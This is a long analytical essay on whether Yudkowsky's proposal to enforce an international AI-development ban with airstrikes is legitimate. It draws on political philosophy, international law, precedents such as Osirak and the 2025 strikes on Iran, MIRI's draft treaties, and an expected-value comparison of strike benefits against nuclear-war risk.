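The third premise holds only if the people threatened by a strike can avoid it. A government can do so by halting work on a forbidden cluster, but an electrician working there or a family living across the road cannot stop the project and may not know what the building is for. In North Korea, the country in Yudkowsky's example, a technician could hardly resign in protest. The argument therefore works best for the officials who decide whether to build the cluster, although they are the people least likely to be inside during a strike.

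Domestic law enforcement also kills bystanders, but people at home can usually vote, sue, or demand an inquiry, while people in another country can't hold the government that bombed them to account in these ways. The 2026 version of the proposal reduces the problem, because a government that receives an explicit warning has time to clear the building. It might also use the time to move the chips, install air defenses, or order the staff to stay. Even so, a government that ignores a warning bears part of the responsibility for later deaths, which it would not if the strike were unannounced.

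The rule has to be clear enough to follow. The 2023 essay was too vague for a government to work out which of its projects were in danger. Yudkowsky's 2026 summary of the treaty is more precise. All the expensive specialized chips used for large AIs would go into a limited number of data centers under international supervision, so a large stock of them anywhere else would be a violation. He pointed out that this adds very little to what nearly everyone is already forbidden to do. While a Russian shopkeeper can apparently commit fraud just by trading, nobody spends billions of dollars on smuggled chips by accident.

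One reader compared the proposal to *Minority Report*, a film in which police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. The strike would also come before any harm, but the people arrested in the film have broken no rule and had no way to comply. The treaty would forbid an act that had already begun before the strike, much as many countries forbid people to keep explosives at home even if nothing has exploded.

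### Weber on the monopoly of force

The idea that only a few actors may legitimately use force is usually introduced through *Politics as a Vocation*, a 1919 lecture by the German sociologist Max Weber. Weber defined the state by its characteristic means rather than its aims, because states have pursued so many different aims. For him, an organization is a state if it succeeds in claiming, over a particular area, what the standard translation calls a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force." Other people and institutions may use force only as far as the state permits.

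Weber called force legitimate if people consider it so, though readers often take the word as praise. He listed three reasons they might: tradition, devotion to an extraordinary leader, and belief in the validity of legal rules. A cruel king's force is legitimate in this sense if his subjects revere him. The definition describes the kind of force Yudkowsky was asking for, but it can't show that anyone ought to obey it.

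A state's monopoly on force ends at its border, which also makes the airstrike harder to justify. Inside Russia, the Russian government successfully claims the right to use force, so an allied bomber that destroyed a Russian data center would violate that government's monopoly. No world state exists to authorize the strike, and a treaty does not create one. The principle that the state may use force and individuals may not applies within a country, but the most controversial part of the essay concerns force between countries.

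### Locke on judging one's own case

Unlike Weber, the English philosopher John Locke wanted to justify government. His *Second Treatise of Civil Government*, first published in 1690, begins with a condition without any government, which he called the state of nature. People there are equal, and a moral law forbids them to harm one another. Since the law would be useless if nobody enforced it, Locke concluded that everyone may punish those who break it. The punishment must be proportionate and may aim only at repairing the harm and preventing more of it.

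Locke expected readers to find this strange and to object that people are bad judges in their own cases. He agreed that people favor themselves and their friends, and that anger leads them to punish too harshly. He thought this was why they need a government. They transfer their private right to punish to the community, which decides disputes by "settled standing rules, indifferent, and the same to all parties." He did not extend this justification to an absolute monarch, because such a ruler still judges his own case and has an army to enforce his judgment.

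On this account, private violence is objectionable even when the attacker is right about the facts. A man who attacks an AI executive makes himself lawmaker, prosecutor, judge and executioner in his own dispute. If he is mistaken, there is no procedure for correcting the mistake before somebody dies. This account also gives a reason to leave the gang off the list, which predictability did not. The gang, too, judges its own case, and its victims have nobody to appeal to.

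The same theory gives the alliance much less authority over a country that stays out of the treaty. Locke argued that a country's laws "reach not a stranger," who never consented to them and has no duty to listen. A ruler has no more power over a foreigner than any person naturally has over another. Locke also held that independent governments are in a state of nature toward one another, and that they leave it only by merging into one political community, not by forming an ordinary league. In his account, a government judges its own members by standing laws but judges injuries from outside case by case. Yudkowsky's proposal tries to apply a standing rule to outsiders too. Announcing the rule makes the alliance's actions more predictable, but it does not make countries outside the treaty subject to that rule.

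Under Locke's theory, the alliance still has some right to act. He thought that anyone in the state of nature may "restrain, or where it is necessary, destroy" what is dangerous to humanity, and a data center that really threatened everyone would seem to qualify. Every person starts with this right, but citizens have handed it over to their governments, which have not handed it to anyone else. An American who believes that an American laboratory endangers the world can petition a legislature and sue in court. If the cluster is in a country that refuses to join the alliance, the United States and that country have no common judge. Locke therefore supports a distinction between the strike and a private attack, but he does so by treating the strike as self-defense among equals. An alliance that acts on this basis is judging its own case, with all the bias he warned about.

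### Huemer's denial

Some philosophers reject the distinction altogether. The American libertarian Huemer (2013), in *The Problem of Authority*, asked what entitles a government to do things that would be wrong for anyone else, and concluded that nothing does. He observed that people who kill large numbers for a political goal are terrorists unless they work for a government, in which case they are soldiers. He kept to this position in *An Introduction to the Problem of Authority* (Huemer 2025), where he summed up the earlier book's thesis as the claim that no state has genuine authority.

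Huemer rejected the usual justifications for state authority. He argued that a social contract fails because he never agreed to one. Some people reply that he agreed implicitly by living in the country, but this assumes that the state already has the right to make him choose between obeying and leaving. A democratic vote fails because a majority cannot make a wrong permissible. If five of your friends want to rob you and three object, the robbery is still wrong.

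The argument about consent applies even more strongly to the essay's proposal than to ordinary government. It can at least be argued that residents of a country accept its laws by staying, but that reasoning can't show that Russia accepted a treaty, because a country can't move away.

Yet Huemer granted that preventing a disaster sometimes requires coercion, though he insisted on using the minimum that will do. If Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, this principle could justify destroying a data center without any theory of political authority, but it would also require the allies to try every milder measure that might work. The same principle lets a private person do whatever a government may do to prevent a disaster, for the same reasons, provided that the act would prevent it and that nothing gentler would. For Huemer, then, the objection to a private attack has to rest on its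 likely results, not on the attacker's lack of official status.

Cato Unbound's *Moral Philosophy, Obligation, and Some Concerns* (2013), a critical libertarian reply to his essay, pointed out that he had divided political authority into legitimacy and obligation. Political legitimacy is a government's right to make certain laws and enforce them by coercion. Political obligation is the citizens' duty to obey even when they would have no duty to obey a private body that gave the same order. This division is useful for the 2023 essay. A country outside the treaty has no duty to obey it, but this does not settle whether the allies may stop the country from building something that could kill them. Similarly, a person may stop a neighbor from setting fire to the street even if the neighbor has no duty to follow that person's house rules.

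A contributor to the *Symposium on Huemer's Problem of Political Authority* objected that if Huemer is right that states lack the authority to impose duties and enforce them, property owners lack it too. Owners claim that other people have a duty to respect their property, and that they may use force, or hire someone to use it, against those who don't. The same objection applies to a critic who calls the treaty mere violence because it rests on force, since the owner of a data center also relies on force to keep people out.

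### The just-war dispute

Philosophers of war have argued over the same question. The traditional doctrine, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth century, holds that only a sovereign authority may wage war, because a private person can take a grievance to a superior and a ruler has none. A ruler's authority to commit his own people to war does not depend on the enemy's consent. This supports the essay's position, because it explains how a strike could be legitimate against a country that never joined the treaty while a private bombing would not be. The tradition also requires a just cause, a last resort and proportionate means, so a properly constituted alliance could still act wrongly.

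Several recent philosophers reject the idea that war has a morality of its own. Jeff McMahan, in *Killing in War* (2009), argued that the same principles govern killing in war and killing in individual self-defense. Helen Frowe developed a similar theory in *Defensive Killing* (2014). Cécile Fabre, in *Cosmopolitan War* (2012), concluded that waging a just war does not require the authority of a state. On such views, whether someone in the data center is a legitimate target depends on how far that person is responsible for the danger, and a declaration by an alliance does not change this. An official who knowingly ordered the building of a superintelligence might be a legitimate target. A cleaner would not be, so the attackers would have to justify her death as a lesser evil that saves many more people.

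This standard is harder for the strike to meet than the traditional one, but it does not rule out private force absolutely. Force must still be necessary, proportionate and likely to succeed, and someone acting alone on his own forecast can seldom know that it is. But those who hold this view cannot condemn a private attack merely by pointing out that no state approved it.

### Four cases

The case of someone who refuses to pay taxes helps to compare the theories. Huemer imagined a man named Sam who demands money from his neighbors for a charity that helps his poor nephews and nieces, and who locks up anyone who refuses. Almost everybody condemns Sam, and Huemer asks why they accept the same conduct from the government. On Yudkowsky's account, part of the answer is that the tax resister knew the amount, the deadline and the penalty, while Sam's neighbors could not know that he would come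 or how many others with nephews would follow him. The tax office must also obey laws it didn't write, and the resister can appeal to a court. If these answers fail and the tax is unjust, the resister may have good reason to refuse payment, but he still has no good reason to shoot the tax collector. The fact that a law is wrong does not by itself justify violence against those who enforce it, as Yudkowsky's example of the councilor was meant to show.

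European Liberal Forum's *Does the state have the right to coerce* (2022) retells another of Huemer's stories, in which looters trouble a village until one resident takes a gun, catches some of them and locks them in his basement for a couple of years. He then asks a neighbor to pay for the service and threatens to lock the neighbor up too if he refuses. Huemer argues that the man is behaving like a simple government. But if the villagers met, chose him for the job, defined looting in writing, appointed someone else to conduct trials, and kept the power to dismiss him, most of us would think the arrangement much better, even if he arrested exactly the same people and put them in the same basement. Huemer's example of the five friends doesn't refute this, because it shows that a vote cannot make robbery right, whereas somebody ought to stop looters, and a vote can settle who will do it and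 under what limits.

The strongest case for private force is that of a resistance fighter under a lawless regime. Locke wrote that when officials openly pervert justice to protect wrongdoers, their acts remain violence, "however coloured with the name, pretences, or forms of law." He allowed people with no judge on earth to "appeal to Heaven," by which he meant taking up arms and leaving the outcome to God. The people John Brown hoped to free could not vote, and no court would recognize their claim to liberty, so the legality of slavery gave them no reason to submit. Yudkowsky's concession about Brown is therefore right, but it means he can no longer condemn an attack simply by calling it unlawful.

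Readers of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* disagreed about how far this permission goes. One suggested that the British Crown might have lost its legitimacy as soon as the American colonists were able to rebel successfully. Another replied that the colonists' leaders instead claimed to be defending particular rights that English law already recognized, and that they needed this claim if they wanted anyone to respect property and other law afterward. The second account is better because the first makes every successful rebel right by definition. The second also sets a demanding test, since people who resort to force have to show that no legal remedy is left, and losing a vote is not enough to show that.

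Another reader asked what should happen "when the Law refuses to act." A legislature that hears the case for an AI ban and rejects it may be making a terrible mistake, but it has not abolished elections or courts. Locke did allow private violence in one case, even in a lawful society. A person may kill a robber who attacks him on the road, because the law cannot intervene in time and a lost life cannot be restored, but he may not kill the robber later to recover what was stolen. Whether a belief in coming extinction creates such an emergency is a separate question.

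The last case is a state that strikes without authority, as when the treaty requires a joint decision but one member's air force bombs a suspected cluster on its own intelligence. Locke wrote that tyranny begins where law ends, and that many people can commit it as easily as one. An official who exceeds his legal power and uses force, he wrote, ceases to be a magistrate and "may be opposed, as any other man." Locke was writing about rulers and their subjects, but his point also applies here, since membership in the treaty gives a government no right to ignore its terms. Yudkowsky's 2023 wording would permit such a strike, because he did not say who decides.

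An airstrike that a government ordered without legal authority would still differ from a private attack in some ways. Everyone would know which government was responsible. Its voters could remove it, its courts might review the order, and the bombed country could negotiate with it or retaliate. But the government could not claim the authority that lawful force is supposed to have, and defenders of the strike would have to justify it as self-defense, just as a private person would.

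### The grounds that survive

Four grounds for the distinction remain after these objections. The attackers must have authorization from a body with a claim to decide for the people concerned. They must be accountable to someone else who can review their actions and punish wrongdoing. The people they threaten must have a real chance to avoid the force. The rule must also apply to everyone, including its enforcers. The table applies these grounds to four ways of enforcing, or claiming to enforce, a limit on AI.

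| Use of force | Authorization | Accountability | Avoidability | Universal application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police close an illegal data center in their own country | The legislature | Courts and elections | High, because the owner knows the law | Yes, if government laboratories close too |
| Allies strike a member that broke the treaty | The member's own consent to the treaty | Whatever review the treaty provides | High for the government, low for the staff | Yes, if every member gets the same treatment |
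| Allies strike a country that never joined | Only the allies' own publics | To the allies' voters, but not to the people bombed | Depends on a clear rule and a warning | Only if the allies obey the ban themselves |
| A private group attacks a laboratory | None | A criminal trial, if the police catch them | Low, because other groups may add their own rules | No |

Lawful force and private violence differ in degree, and a strike on a country outside the agreement falls between police work and private violence. The original essay put such a strike closer to private violence than it needed to, because it named no body to make the decision, provided for no review and required no warning. The case for calling the strike lawful force is therefore much weaker than it is for a domestic ban. But Yudkowsky's conclusion still holds that advocating state enforcement does not commit anyone to private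 attacks. Even in the weakest form of state action in the table, whoever uses force is known and answers to somebody, and a person can reasonably support force under those conditions while opposing it without them.

The essay best meets the condition that the rule apply to everyone. Yudkowsky demanded that the allies shut down their own large clusters and allow no exception for their governments or militaries. Otherwise, an alliance that bombed its rivals' data centers would be protecting its lead in AI, and the countries it threatened would have good reason to regard the treaty as a protection racket. This is also the condition powerful states would be most tempted to break, because they would be giving up the most valuable machines and would control the aircraft that enforce the rule.

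## Whether a strike on a country outside the treaty would be lawful

Yudkowsky relies on the moral difference between lawful force and private violence, so his defense of the airstrike depends on its being lawful. The world has no legislature, so whether one country may lawfully bomb another depends mostly on what governments have agreed to. The most important agreements are the UN Charter of 1945, which limits when states may use force, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, which sets out how treaties work.

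### The rules on treaties and force

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty "does not create either obligations or rights for a third State without its consent." If the United States, China and Britain banned large training runs and Russia stayed out, Russia would have no legal duty to observe the ban. Under Article 38, a treaty rule can still bind states outside the treaty if it becomes customary law. But this requires wide and consistent practice, and a state that objects from the start can usually remain exempt.

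The UN Charter governs whether the allies may bomb Russia anyway. Article 2(4) forbids states to use or threaten force against another country's territory or independence. The Charter makes two main exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs," and Chapter VII lets the Security Council authorize force. Lawyers usually add consent, since force that a government invites is not used against it. The allies could not avoid these rules by permitting strikes in their own treaty, because Article 103 puts a state's duties under the Charter above its duties under any other agreement.

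The UN Charter also bans threats of force. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, held that if a use of force would be illegal, a declared readiness to use it is illegal too. Yudkowsky wanted the allies to announce their intentions well in advance so that other governments could avoid the strike. If the strike would be unlawful, the announcement would break the Charter even if nobody ever built a forbidden cluster.

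### The nuclear outsiders

Critics of the essay often pointed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has 191 parties and is the closest existing model for a worldwide ban on a dangerous technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it. All three built nuclear weapons, and no country bombed them for doing so. One reader of the essay concluded that Yudkowsky's plan to bomb countries outside an AI treaty was "very much contrary to international law." Another knew of no treaty that approved force against a non-signatory, except defense pacts such as NATO's, which apply after somebody attacks a member.

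The Biological Weapons Convention, which a defender of the essay offered as a parallel, gives little support for such a strike either. A member that suspects another of cheating may complain to the Security Council, but the convention gives it no right to attack that member or a country outside the convention.

Yudkowsky had already conceded that his proposal was extraordinary. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the model treaty that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a fuller reply. It credits the NPT with keeping the number of nuclear states down, but argues that an AI treaty can't allow even one exception, because a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. This explains why someone who shares that fear would want a stricter regime than the NPT, but it doesn't show that existing law permits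 one.

### A member that agreed to enforcement

A strike on a treaty member could most plausibly be called enforcement in the ordinary sense, but only if the member had agreed to a treaty whose text permits strikes. Breaking a treaty does not by itself make it lawful to attack a country. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, the other parties may suspend or end a treaty after a serious breach. They may also retaliate by breaking some of their own obligations to the offender, but not the obligation to refrain from force.

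The African Union's founding act of 2000 has a clause of this kind. It gives the Union the right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, if the assembled heads of government decide to do so. In late 2015 the Union's security council threatened to use the clause to send troops to Burundi. Burundi's government refused to admit them, and the Union's heads of government declined to send them.

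Lawyers disagree about whether consent given in a treaty years earlier is still valid when the current government objects. Some also think this kind of enforcement needs the Security Council's approval even if the consent is valid. A strike on a consenting member is therefore legally defensible, but not certain to be lawful. The legal case is stronger if the treaty names airstrikes and specifies who may order them.

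### A strike the Security Council authorizes

Chapter VII offers a much firmer basis. Under Article 39 the Council decides whether something is a threat to peace. It can then impose sanctions under Article 41 or, if it thinks sanctions would be inadequate, authorize military action under Article 42. The Charter doesn't define a threat to peace, so the Council could apply the term to a data center. A country that never joined the AI treaty could not object that it hadn't consented, because it agreed to carry out the Council's decisions when it joined the UN.

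The Council can also make general rules. Its Resolution 1540 of 2004 required every state to pass laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could apply the limit on training runs to every state, which would largely remove the problem of states that had not signed the treaty.

A Security Council resolution authorizing a strike needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. In the case Yudkowsky chose in 2023, Russia refuses to join the treaty, and it would veto a strike on itself. France would likewise veto a strike on a data center in Paris, which is Alioto's example. North Korea, which Yudkowsky chose in 2026, has no veto, so the Council could authorize that strike. Whether the proposal is lawful therefore depends heavily on which country stays out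 of the treaty.

In a debate with Alioto, Shapira tried to isolate the question of lawfulness by imagining a UN meeting at which every government voted for the treaty and 60 percent of the people in each country supported it. Anyone who broke the treaty and refused to stop would, in the worst case, face an airstrike. Alioto accepted the scenario but would not promise to support the strike without knowing the details.

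The hypothetical is too easy a test of the essay's proposal, because if every government votes for the treaty and then joins it, no country is left outside it to strike. Another of Shapira's examples comes closer to the real difficulty. Every country except one agrees to stop emitting the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the UN votes for sanctions against the holdout. But a treaty does not bind a country that hasn't joined it, even if the other 192 have. A vote in the UN General Assembly, where every country has a seat, would not authorize force either, because the Assembly can only recommend it. A large majority would give a strike more political legitimacy, but the strike would still need Security Council authorization or a valid claim of self-defense to be lawful.

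Shapira objected that an alliance of only the United States and China would deny other countries their veto. Only the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have a veto, but he was right that the authority to approve a strike lies with the Council.

### A coalition acting on its own decision

The essay's wording covers a coalition that bombs a country outside the treaty without the UN Security Council's approval. To be lawful, such a strike would have to count as self-defense, and lawyers disagree about how early the right to self-defense begins. On the strictest reading of Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state must wait until an attack has started. Many governments and scholars allow a state to act against an attack that is about to happen. They usually cite the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces crossed into New York and destroyed a ship that was supplying rebels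 in Canada. U.S. Secretary of State Daniel Webster later wrote that the need for such an act must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." Few lawyers accept a right to strike against a danger that may only develop later.

A half-built data center does not meet this test. Nobody has attacked anyone, months may pass before the first training run, and the allies have time to negotiate. The government building it may not intend to harm anybody, whereas an armed attack normally means using force against someone.

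Yudkowsky's defenders could answer that the imminence test only suits dangers that people can still resist once they appear. If a superintelligence would defeat every defense, the last chance to stop it comes before it exists. Some lawyers have made the same argument about nuclear and terrorist threats, saying that a state may act in its last window of opportunity even if no attack is imminent. This is the best legal argument for the strike, but it requires the allies to show that the window is closing. Construction of the data center alone doesn't show that, particularly if the allies could still cut off its supply of chips. The argument would also let each state decide for itself which foreign technologies are intolerable, so a country that regarded an American laboratory as a mortal threat could use it to justify an attack.

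Necessity fits a danger that nobody intends better than self-defense does. A state may plead necessity if breaking a legal duty is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. In 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground in international waters off Cornwall, and Britain bombed the abandoned wreck to burn off its oil before more reached the coast. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts statements of international law, later treated this as an example of necessity. A strike on a data center would differ greatly from that case because it would hit a staffed building in another country. The Commission also concluded that necessity cannot excuse a breach of the most fundamental rules, which include the ban on aggression.

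The strike described in the essay would be illegal under the law as most states and scholars understand it, but that doesn't prove it would be wrong. After NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 to stop atrocities in Kosovo, without the UN Security Council's approval, an independent commission called the campaign "illegal but legitimate." Yudkowsky could defend the strike in the same way, but he would have to stop calling it lawful under international law and argue that the danger justifies breaking that law.

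### Osirak

Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor is a poor precedent for arguing that such a strike would be lawful. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed the French-supplied reactor before its operators had fueled it, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel claimed self-defense, arguing that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons.

The Security Council rejected this claim twelve days later. *Security Council resolution 487 (1981)* condemns the attack as a "clear violation of the Charter" and quotes Article 2(4). All fifteen Council members voted for it, including the United States, Israel's closest ally. The Council held that Iraq was entitled to redress but imposed no sanctions on Israel.

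Osirak also reverses the roles in Yudkowsky's proposal, because a country outside the treaty attacked a member. Iraq belonged to the NPT and had accepted inspections, while Israel had never joined, and no treaty authorized the attack. The precedent shows only that a state can carry out such a strike and suffer little for it. The reader who knew of no treaty permitting force against outsiders thought Israel had been right to attack, but still refused to count the raid as a legal precedent.

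Yudkowsky cited the raid partly because he thought it had worked. He believed that without it, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Historians disagree. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued that Iraq had been drifting toward the ability to build nuclear weapons but had no determined program to do so, and that Israel's raid persuaded Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. The reactor it destroyed was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French engineers and international inspectors were watching it.

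In *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011), Hal Brands and David Palkki used captured Iraqi records to argue that Saddam had long wanted nuclear weapons to help him fight Israel. This makes it less likely that the raid created his ambition. Israel's defenders add that the raid closed off the plutonium route and gained time. Still, a leader may want a bomb for years and pursue it seriously only after someone attacks him. The airstrike was not enough to end Iraq's pursuit of a bomb. The secret program was still running in 1991, and the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended it.

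A coalition might be more successful against a data center, because it could also stop the target from replacing what it lost. MIRI's governance team points out that American companies design most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced circuits. A country cut off from these suppliers would struggle to rebuild. But it might scatter its surviving chips among smaller sites, as Iraq hid its later work, and the coalition would then have to find them without inspectors.

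### The strikes on Iran

The most recent large test of the law came in June 2025, when Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear facilities. American aircraft attacked nine days later, partly to disable the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. Iran is a party to the NPT. The day before the first strikes, the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had declared Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, but neither that finding nor the treaty authorized anyone to bomb the country.

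The attackers therefore relied on self-defense. Israel called its operation preemptive, and the United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defense with Israel. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic concluded soon after the first strikes that Israel's attack was illegal, because the public evidence did not show that Iran was about to attack or that force was the only way to stop it. Other lawyers argued that Israel and Iran were already at war, having exchanged direct strikes since April 2024, so Israel did not need to show that an attack was imminent or provide a new justification for each operation.

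An AI coalition could not use the argument from an existing war unless it was already fighting the country that built the cluster. Israel's claim that it had to act before Iran could finish a bomb is much closer to the argument Yudkowsky needs. That claim won more political support than Israel's similar claim had in 1981. G7 leaders affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, and the Security Council did not condemn the strikes. Governments may be growing more tolerant of preventive strikes, or they may just be reluctant to criticize an ally. The lack of a condemnation is weak evidence that the law has changed, because the United States, one of the attackers, could have vetoed any resolution.

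Data centers became targets in the 2026 Iran war. In March, Amazon reported that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran was not enforcing a limit on AI, but the attacks illustrate further legal requirements for Yudkowsky's proposed airstrike. Whether or not a war is lawful, each target must contribute effectively to the enemy's military action, and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive. A commercial data center serving banks and shops would not normally be a lawful target. The allies would have to argue that a training run was a military threat, even if a private company was conducting it for profit.

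### The two draft treaties

The treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and a closely related MIRI paper supply many of the details missing from the essay. The paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), adapts the design to a coalition led by the United States and China. Both drafts would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The 10²⁴ limit is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations.

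For verification, Article V of the book's treaty gives members 120 days to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared and monitored facilities. Article VII allows inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. If inspectors can't establish what the chips are being used for, the owner must switch them off. Under Article X, a member must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a request, up to twenty times a year. Whistleblowers and their families would receive asylum.

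The drafts differ over who orders these inspections. The book's treaty creates a fifteen-member council that can approve an inspection by majority vote. The Security Council's five permanent members have reserved seats but no veto. Scher and colleagues start with a council of only the United States and China and require consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself. They expect both countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies.

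Countries that stay out would face pressure well before any airstrike. Under Article I of the book's treaty, only members could own or run hardware that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and under Article VI, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders. MIRI's governance team also proposes offering outsiders supervised computing time if they join, banning imports of their AI services if they don't, and arresting researchers who move abroad to continue forbidden work. Much of this is compatible with Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, under which a treaty cannot bind a country without its consent. States may generally refuse to sell chips to a country that hasn't joined, though trade agreements and the limits of their criminal jurisdiction might restrict the other measures.

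Under Article XI, which covers disputes between members, a member accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If this doesn't resolve the dispute, the council can demand more monitoring, require the member to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the drafts call "Protective Actions."

Article XII of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows measures ranging from cyberattacks and the seizure of chips to military strikes. They are a last resort, and except in an emergency they must come after steps such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or try to overthrow the government. It must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements," a looser standard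 than the law of war imposes.

This treaty greatly improves on the essay in several respects, but it leaves the essay's main legal problem in place. Any member may attack on its own if it has "credible evidence" that a party or a non-party is developing superintelligence or "imminently intends" to start. It needs neither a vote of the treaty's council nor the Security Council's consent. The treaty's council reviews the strike afterward, and if the United States had ordered it, an American representative would be among the reviewers.

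Article XII bases this power on self-defense under Article 51 of the Charter, but it requires forbidden AI work to be imminent, rather than an attack as in the *Caroline* tradition. The book's treaty also presumes that any unauthorized development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence. A country outside the treaty that repeated the training of DeepSeek-R1 could therefore be open to attack for "violating" articles it had never accepted, without anyone having to prove that it was seeking superintelligence.

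Scher and colleagues cite Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the 2025 strikes on Iran as precedents. Chapter VII is a real source of authority, but that authority belongs to the Security Council, not to any state that feels threatened. The other examples show what powerful states have done, and the legality of each is disputed. The drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law and offer the book's treaty as an illustration for experts to revise.

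Article XII is much stronger when applied to members, because they agree in advance that a strike meeting its conditions is not aggression and that they will not retaliate. An ordinary arms treaty lacks such explicit consent. Article XV is meant to extend that consent to members that leave. A departing state must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters, and it remains open to attack if it later pursues superintelligence. The Vienna Convention frees a state from a treaty once it withdraws, unless the treaty provides otherwise, so this clause has some legal basis.

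Such a clause may achieve little in practice, as North Korea shows. According to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, North Korea claims to have left the NPT more than two decades ago, but the other parties do not recognize its exit as legally valid. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, and the Security Council responded to its first test, in 2006, with sanctions but never authorized an attack.

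Requiring the Security Council's approval for any strike on a country outside the treaty would fix much of Article XII, as would asking the Council to make the training limits binding on every country from the start. A coalition led by the United States and China would include two of the five permanent members. If Britain, France and Russia joined too, none of the five would have a clear reason to use its veto, and a strike on North Korea could be lawful. If Russia stayed out, the coalition could still refuse to sell it chips, but could not lawfully bomb a Russian data center merely because Russia was building one.

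## Whether the threat is worth the risk of nuclear war

A lawful strike can still be reckless. Even if the Security Council authorized an attack on a North Korean data center, North Korea could respond by attacking Seoul with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky wanted states to accept some risk of this kind, so he needs to show that the risk is worth taking as well as that the strike would be lawful.

### When a strike would save lives

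Many people could accept Yudkowsky's view that extinction by AI would be worse than a full nuclear exchange, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. But that ranking alone doesn't justify a strike that risks nuclear war. Going blind is worse than breaking an arm, yet few people would accept a high risk of a broken arm to make blindness very slightly less likely. A strike makes sense only if the danger from the data center is large enough, and the strike effective enough, to outweigh the danger of war.

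Suppose a country is about to start a forbidden training run. Let *p* be the chance that the data center, left alone, causes human extinction, and *q* the chance that a strike removes that danger. Let *r* be the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war, and *f* the share of humanity that the war would kill. Counting only people alive today, the expected share of humanity lost is *p* if the allies do nothing. If they strike, the expected loss from AI falls to *p* × (1 − *q*), but the risk of war adds *r* × *f*. Striking therefore saves lives in expectation only if *p* × *q* is greater than *r* × *f*.

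The following numbers are purely illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. If *q* is 0.5, *r* is 0.1 and *f* is 0.3, then *p* must exceed 6 percent. In a world of eight billion people, a data center with exactly that risk would kill 480 million people in expectation. A strike would halve this to 240 million, but the risk of war would add another 240 million. (This counts anyone who would die in both disasters twice. Correcting for that lowers the threshold to about 5.8 percent.)

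| Illustrative case | *q* | *r* | *f* | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible site, moderate risk of war | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 6% |
| Hidden or scattered site | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 15% |
| Visible site in a great power | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 30% |
| Hidden site in a great power | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 75% |
| Visible site in a country with a small nuclear arsenal | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2% |

If *q* fell to 0.1 for the hidden site in a great power, the threshold would be 150 percent, so no danger could justify the strike.

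Yudkowsky thinks *p* is close to 1 for any superintelligence built with present methods. At that level, even a strike certain to start a nuclear war would save lives if *q* were greater than *f*. He could therefore write that the allies should destroy a Russian cluster even if they knew Russia would retaliate with nuclear weapons. Someone who puts *p* at 2 percent would reject every strike in the table except the last.

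It is easy to overestimate *p* and *q*. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction this century should assign much less than that to one half-built cluster, and should count only the danger that remains after the allies have tried sanctions and cut off the supply of chips. Even a direct hit does not guarantee a high *q*, because the country may rebuild, or somebody else may train the same AI a year later. The strike would then only delay the danger, which helps only if people use the extra time well.

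Haldar blamed the willingness to risk nuclear war on longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future. He cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that the future could hold 10⁵⁸ human minds, including simulated ones. Haldar wrote that a billion deaths today look insignificant beside such a number. But the case for a strike doesn't depend on future people, since everyone counted in the example is already alive. Including future generations would lower the threshold for a strike, because survivors of a nuclear war could have descendants.

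### Making a threat and carrying it out

Yudkowsky proposed a conditional threat, which is meant to make bombing unnecessary. Let *c* be the chance that the target gives in, which would end the danger without a strike. If the target refuses, the allies attack. With the first row's numbers and *c* at 0.8, the threat saves lives in expectation whenever *p* exceeds about 0.7 percent, compared with 6 percent for the strike itself. So a threat may be worth making even if the attack would not be worth carrying out.

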